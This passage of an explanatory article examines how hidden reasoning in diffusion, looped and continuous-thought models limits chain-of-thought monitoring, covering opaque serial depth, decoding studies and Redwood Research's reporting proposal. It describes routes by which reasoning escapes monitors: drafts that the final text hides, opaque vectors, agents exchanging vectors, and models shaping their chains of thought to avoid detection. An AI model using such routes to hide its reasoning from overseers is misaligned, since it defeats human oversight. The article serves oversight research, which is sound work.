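Huginn's developers described a scheme like this and noted that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. A trained model may make little use of such a path, but to establish the model's depth, an overseer would still need to know how the cache works as well as the number of loops per token. In his statement about Astra's depth, Pachocki didn't specify whether he meant one token or a whole text.

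### Half-finished drafts

DiffusionGemma, which writes in blocks of 256 tokens, shows how much depends on the choice of readable points. For one pass, including reading the prompt, Engels and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 23,571. For the maximum of 48 passes with unreadable drafts, it is 608,016, so each extra pass adds about 12,400. A typical block takes about 13 passes, which gives

23,571 + 12 × 12,435 ≈ 172,800

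or roughly eight times the 21,235 of the Gemma 4 model it came from. If the drafts are readable, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Either way, the count starts again after each block, because the finished tokens are plain text.

DiffusionGemma does less sequential computation than Gemma 4 to produce a block. Gemma 4 needs 256 passes to produce 256 tokens, and each pass produces a token people can read. DiffusionGemma needs about a twentieth as many passes, but people may be unable to follow what happens between the first pass and the last.

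The model carries both its draft, which consists of tokens, and a vector for each position from one pass to the next. Each vector is the average of all the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Engels and colleagues tested whether these vectors carry any information beyond a short list of candidates. When they kept the information about tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest, the model did as well as before on tests of maths, science and code.

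They then examined the remaining candidates on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85% of these candidates either appeared in the final text within ten places of that position or were similar in meaning to a token that did. This is a loose definition of similarity, since it includes a token's 50 nearest neighbours. The vectors therefore probably hold mostly guesses about the final text, but up to 15% of the early candidates remain unexplained.

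Redwood Research accepts drafts made only of tokens, like those of LLaDA and Dream, as readable points. It doesn't accept DiffusionGemma's vectors, because pre-training on text never gave such mixtures a meaning. Redwood Research disagrees with Engels and colleagues partly because it wants a rule that companies can apply before they train a model, while Engels and colleagues examined one finished model. Their result might not hold for a successor, and they warn that a lot of reinforcement learning could make vectors like DiffusionGemma's more opaque.

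A readable draft also may not explain how the model reached the next one. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning. An early draft gave 9. Over the next three passes, the model filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. The finished text doesn't show that the answer changed.

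In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In a successful attempt, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text was missing a digit that the calculation had depended on. An overseer would have to keep the drafts as well as the final answer to follow this kind of reasoning.

A monitor that read only the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. The tests don't fully settle the matter, because DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many blocks, and the reasoning from block to block is ordinary left-to-right text. Answers that fit in one block would better test diffusion itself. DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor, so the comparison may slightly understate how readable its reasoning is.

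### Decoding continuous thoughts

Coconut and CODI are a harder test because they replace all the written steps with vectors. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used both methods to train GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six continuous thoughts each.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the thoughts. On the two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer when the program cut the thoughts short or skipped them, which agrees with the earlier evidence on ProsQA. Interpreting those vectors would explain little, so they continued only with GSM8K, where the models did use the thoughts.

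To read a thought, they applied the model's output layer to it and listed the ten most probable tokens. One problem was to find how long Carmen spent on three crosswords of 10 minutes each and eight sudokus of 5 minutes each. For successive thoughts from Coconut on GPT-2, the most probable token was 30, then 40, then 70, with other tokens in between. The three numbers are the two products and their sum, as a written solution would give them.

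A program then searched for complete solutions in this way, working backwards from the answer through each step's result and the numbers used to calculate it. The table shows the share of problems for which it found a correct solution.

| Case | Solutions found, % |
|---|---|
| Right answers, numbers from the question allowed | 65 to 93 |
| Right answers, numbers from the thoughts only: Coconut on GPT-2 | 65 |
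| Right answers, numbers from the thoughts only: the other three models | 8 to 17 |
| Wrong answers, numbers from the question allowed | 24 to 36 |
| Solutions to unrelated problems, as a check | 2 to 8 |

The last row shows that the search doesn't find solutions just anywhere. But the third row limits what the method can show. Three of the four models stored their intermediate results but not the numbers used to calculate them, and none of the models usually stored whether they had added or multiplied, so the reader can see 30 and 40 but has to work out where they came from.

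Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method that doesn't need a known solution. The program guesses a step, such as 10 × 3 = 30, then changes the 10 in the question to another number and checks whether the 30 changes as it should. With three such checks per step, it found a full solution for 93% of right answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when at least one check had to succeed, and 67% when all three did. The figures for Coconut on Llama were up to 49 points lower, so the vectors were less readable in the larger model. CODI's results changed little between the two models.

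These results are evidence against the idea that continuous thoughts are inherently unreadable, but they give weaker support for using decoding for oversight. The models are small, the problems take only a few steps, and both methods train on written solutions, which probably taught the models to store the same intermediate results. Decoding also worked less well on wrong answers. For Coconut on GPT-2, the share of verified solutions was up to 62 percentage points lower than for correct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a failure to decode could itself be a warning sign, though it would not show an overseer what had gone wrong.

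### Better prediction, less need to write

A model can also come to need less written reasoning without added layers, by making better use of those it has. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examined two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, or how far a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. Low scores on both are better for oversight.

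Both lower perplexity after pre-training and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could raise controllability. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Earlier OpenAI research was more encouraging because it found that controllability fell quickly with more post-training.

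OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are indirect. Inc. Russia, which says the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, also reports that in some tests the models with more control over their text were no better at avoiding detection.

Twelve days after the study, Pachocki published figures on how far perplexity has fallen on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at around the last level, even though the drop to it looks small.

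The fall has not been steady. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, despite being almost three years apart, and that the large improvement began with GPT-5.3. This timing fits the recent jump in what OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning, including Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on maths, but we can't tell from it how much is due to better pre-training and how much to architecture.

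OpenAI's explanation for Astra's lower monitorability has become less definite. In September, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that Korbak, then at the company, attributed it to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". The November study, which Korbak co-wrote, names both as influences on reasoning without text, but that doesn't mean both were important in Astra's case.

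If better prediction alone reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, then avoiding loops and continuous thoughts will delay the loss of monitorability but won't prevent it. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Perplexity is an awkward basis for a limit because developers use different test texts and split them into tokens differently. It also doesn't measure whatever a model gains from reasoning at length.

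Developers could regain some monitorability by using more computation. Inc. Russia reports earlier OpenAI findings that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so a company serving millions of requests has a strong reason to choose the larger one.

### Whether hidden reasoning could be easier to interpret

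Korbak and colleagues fear that a model that reasons in vectors might not need to put any of its thoughts into words. Overseers would then lose evidence that they can now read in plain language without special tools. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, however, conclude that such models are easier to interpret than people had assumed.

The hopeful view has some merit. A written chain of thought can mislead readers about what the model did, whereas a continuous thought is part of the model's calculation. Researchers can test their interpretation of a continuous thought directly by changing a number in the question and checking whether the thought changes with it, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did. They also have only six vectors to examine.

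But all the encouraging evidence comes from vectors that training had tied closely to language. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and DiffusionGemma's vectors are averages of token embeddings. These vectors are probably readable because of that tie. If a model learned to reason in vectors from rewards alone, its training would do much less to maintain the tie, and tools that look for familiar words might find nothing useful. Redwood Research expects tools for reading hidden states to become less effective as models grow, and doubts that these tools can fully replace the chain of thought.

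The present evidence favours keeping reasoning in text where developers have a choice. If they use vectors instead, the results suggest they should train the vectors to stay close to words, and test how accurately the vectors can be decoded when the reasoning goes wrong.

### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

Outsiders can't run any of these comparisons on the leading models, because companies keep their architectures secret. On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed that companies do three things:

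- Report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, with opaque serial depth as the basic measure, and have a third party verify the figures.
- Share evidence about monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the full results and run experiments of their own.
- Publish a policy that says which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would clear one, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

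The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood Research wants prototypes included because an architecture is easier to abandon early in development. It also wants companies to say whether their AI agents send each other vectors instead of text, since several shallow models could together carry out a long hidden computation.

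Companies could have their claims verified without handing over their designs. A third party could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Companies could state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way, which would also avoid the disagreement between the two counting methods. A company could instead report whether a new design improves a model's ability without a chain of thought faster than its overall ability. That would detect improvements that leave depth unchanged, such as the one OpenAI found from lower perplexity.

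Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), part of the idea already has official backing in Europe, where the EU's code of practice turns the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing to the AI Office. The third request addresses a gap in what OpenAI has said so far. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" but, as Gizmodo notes, doesn't say how it would define that limit.
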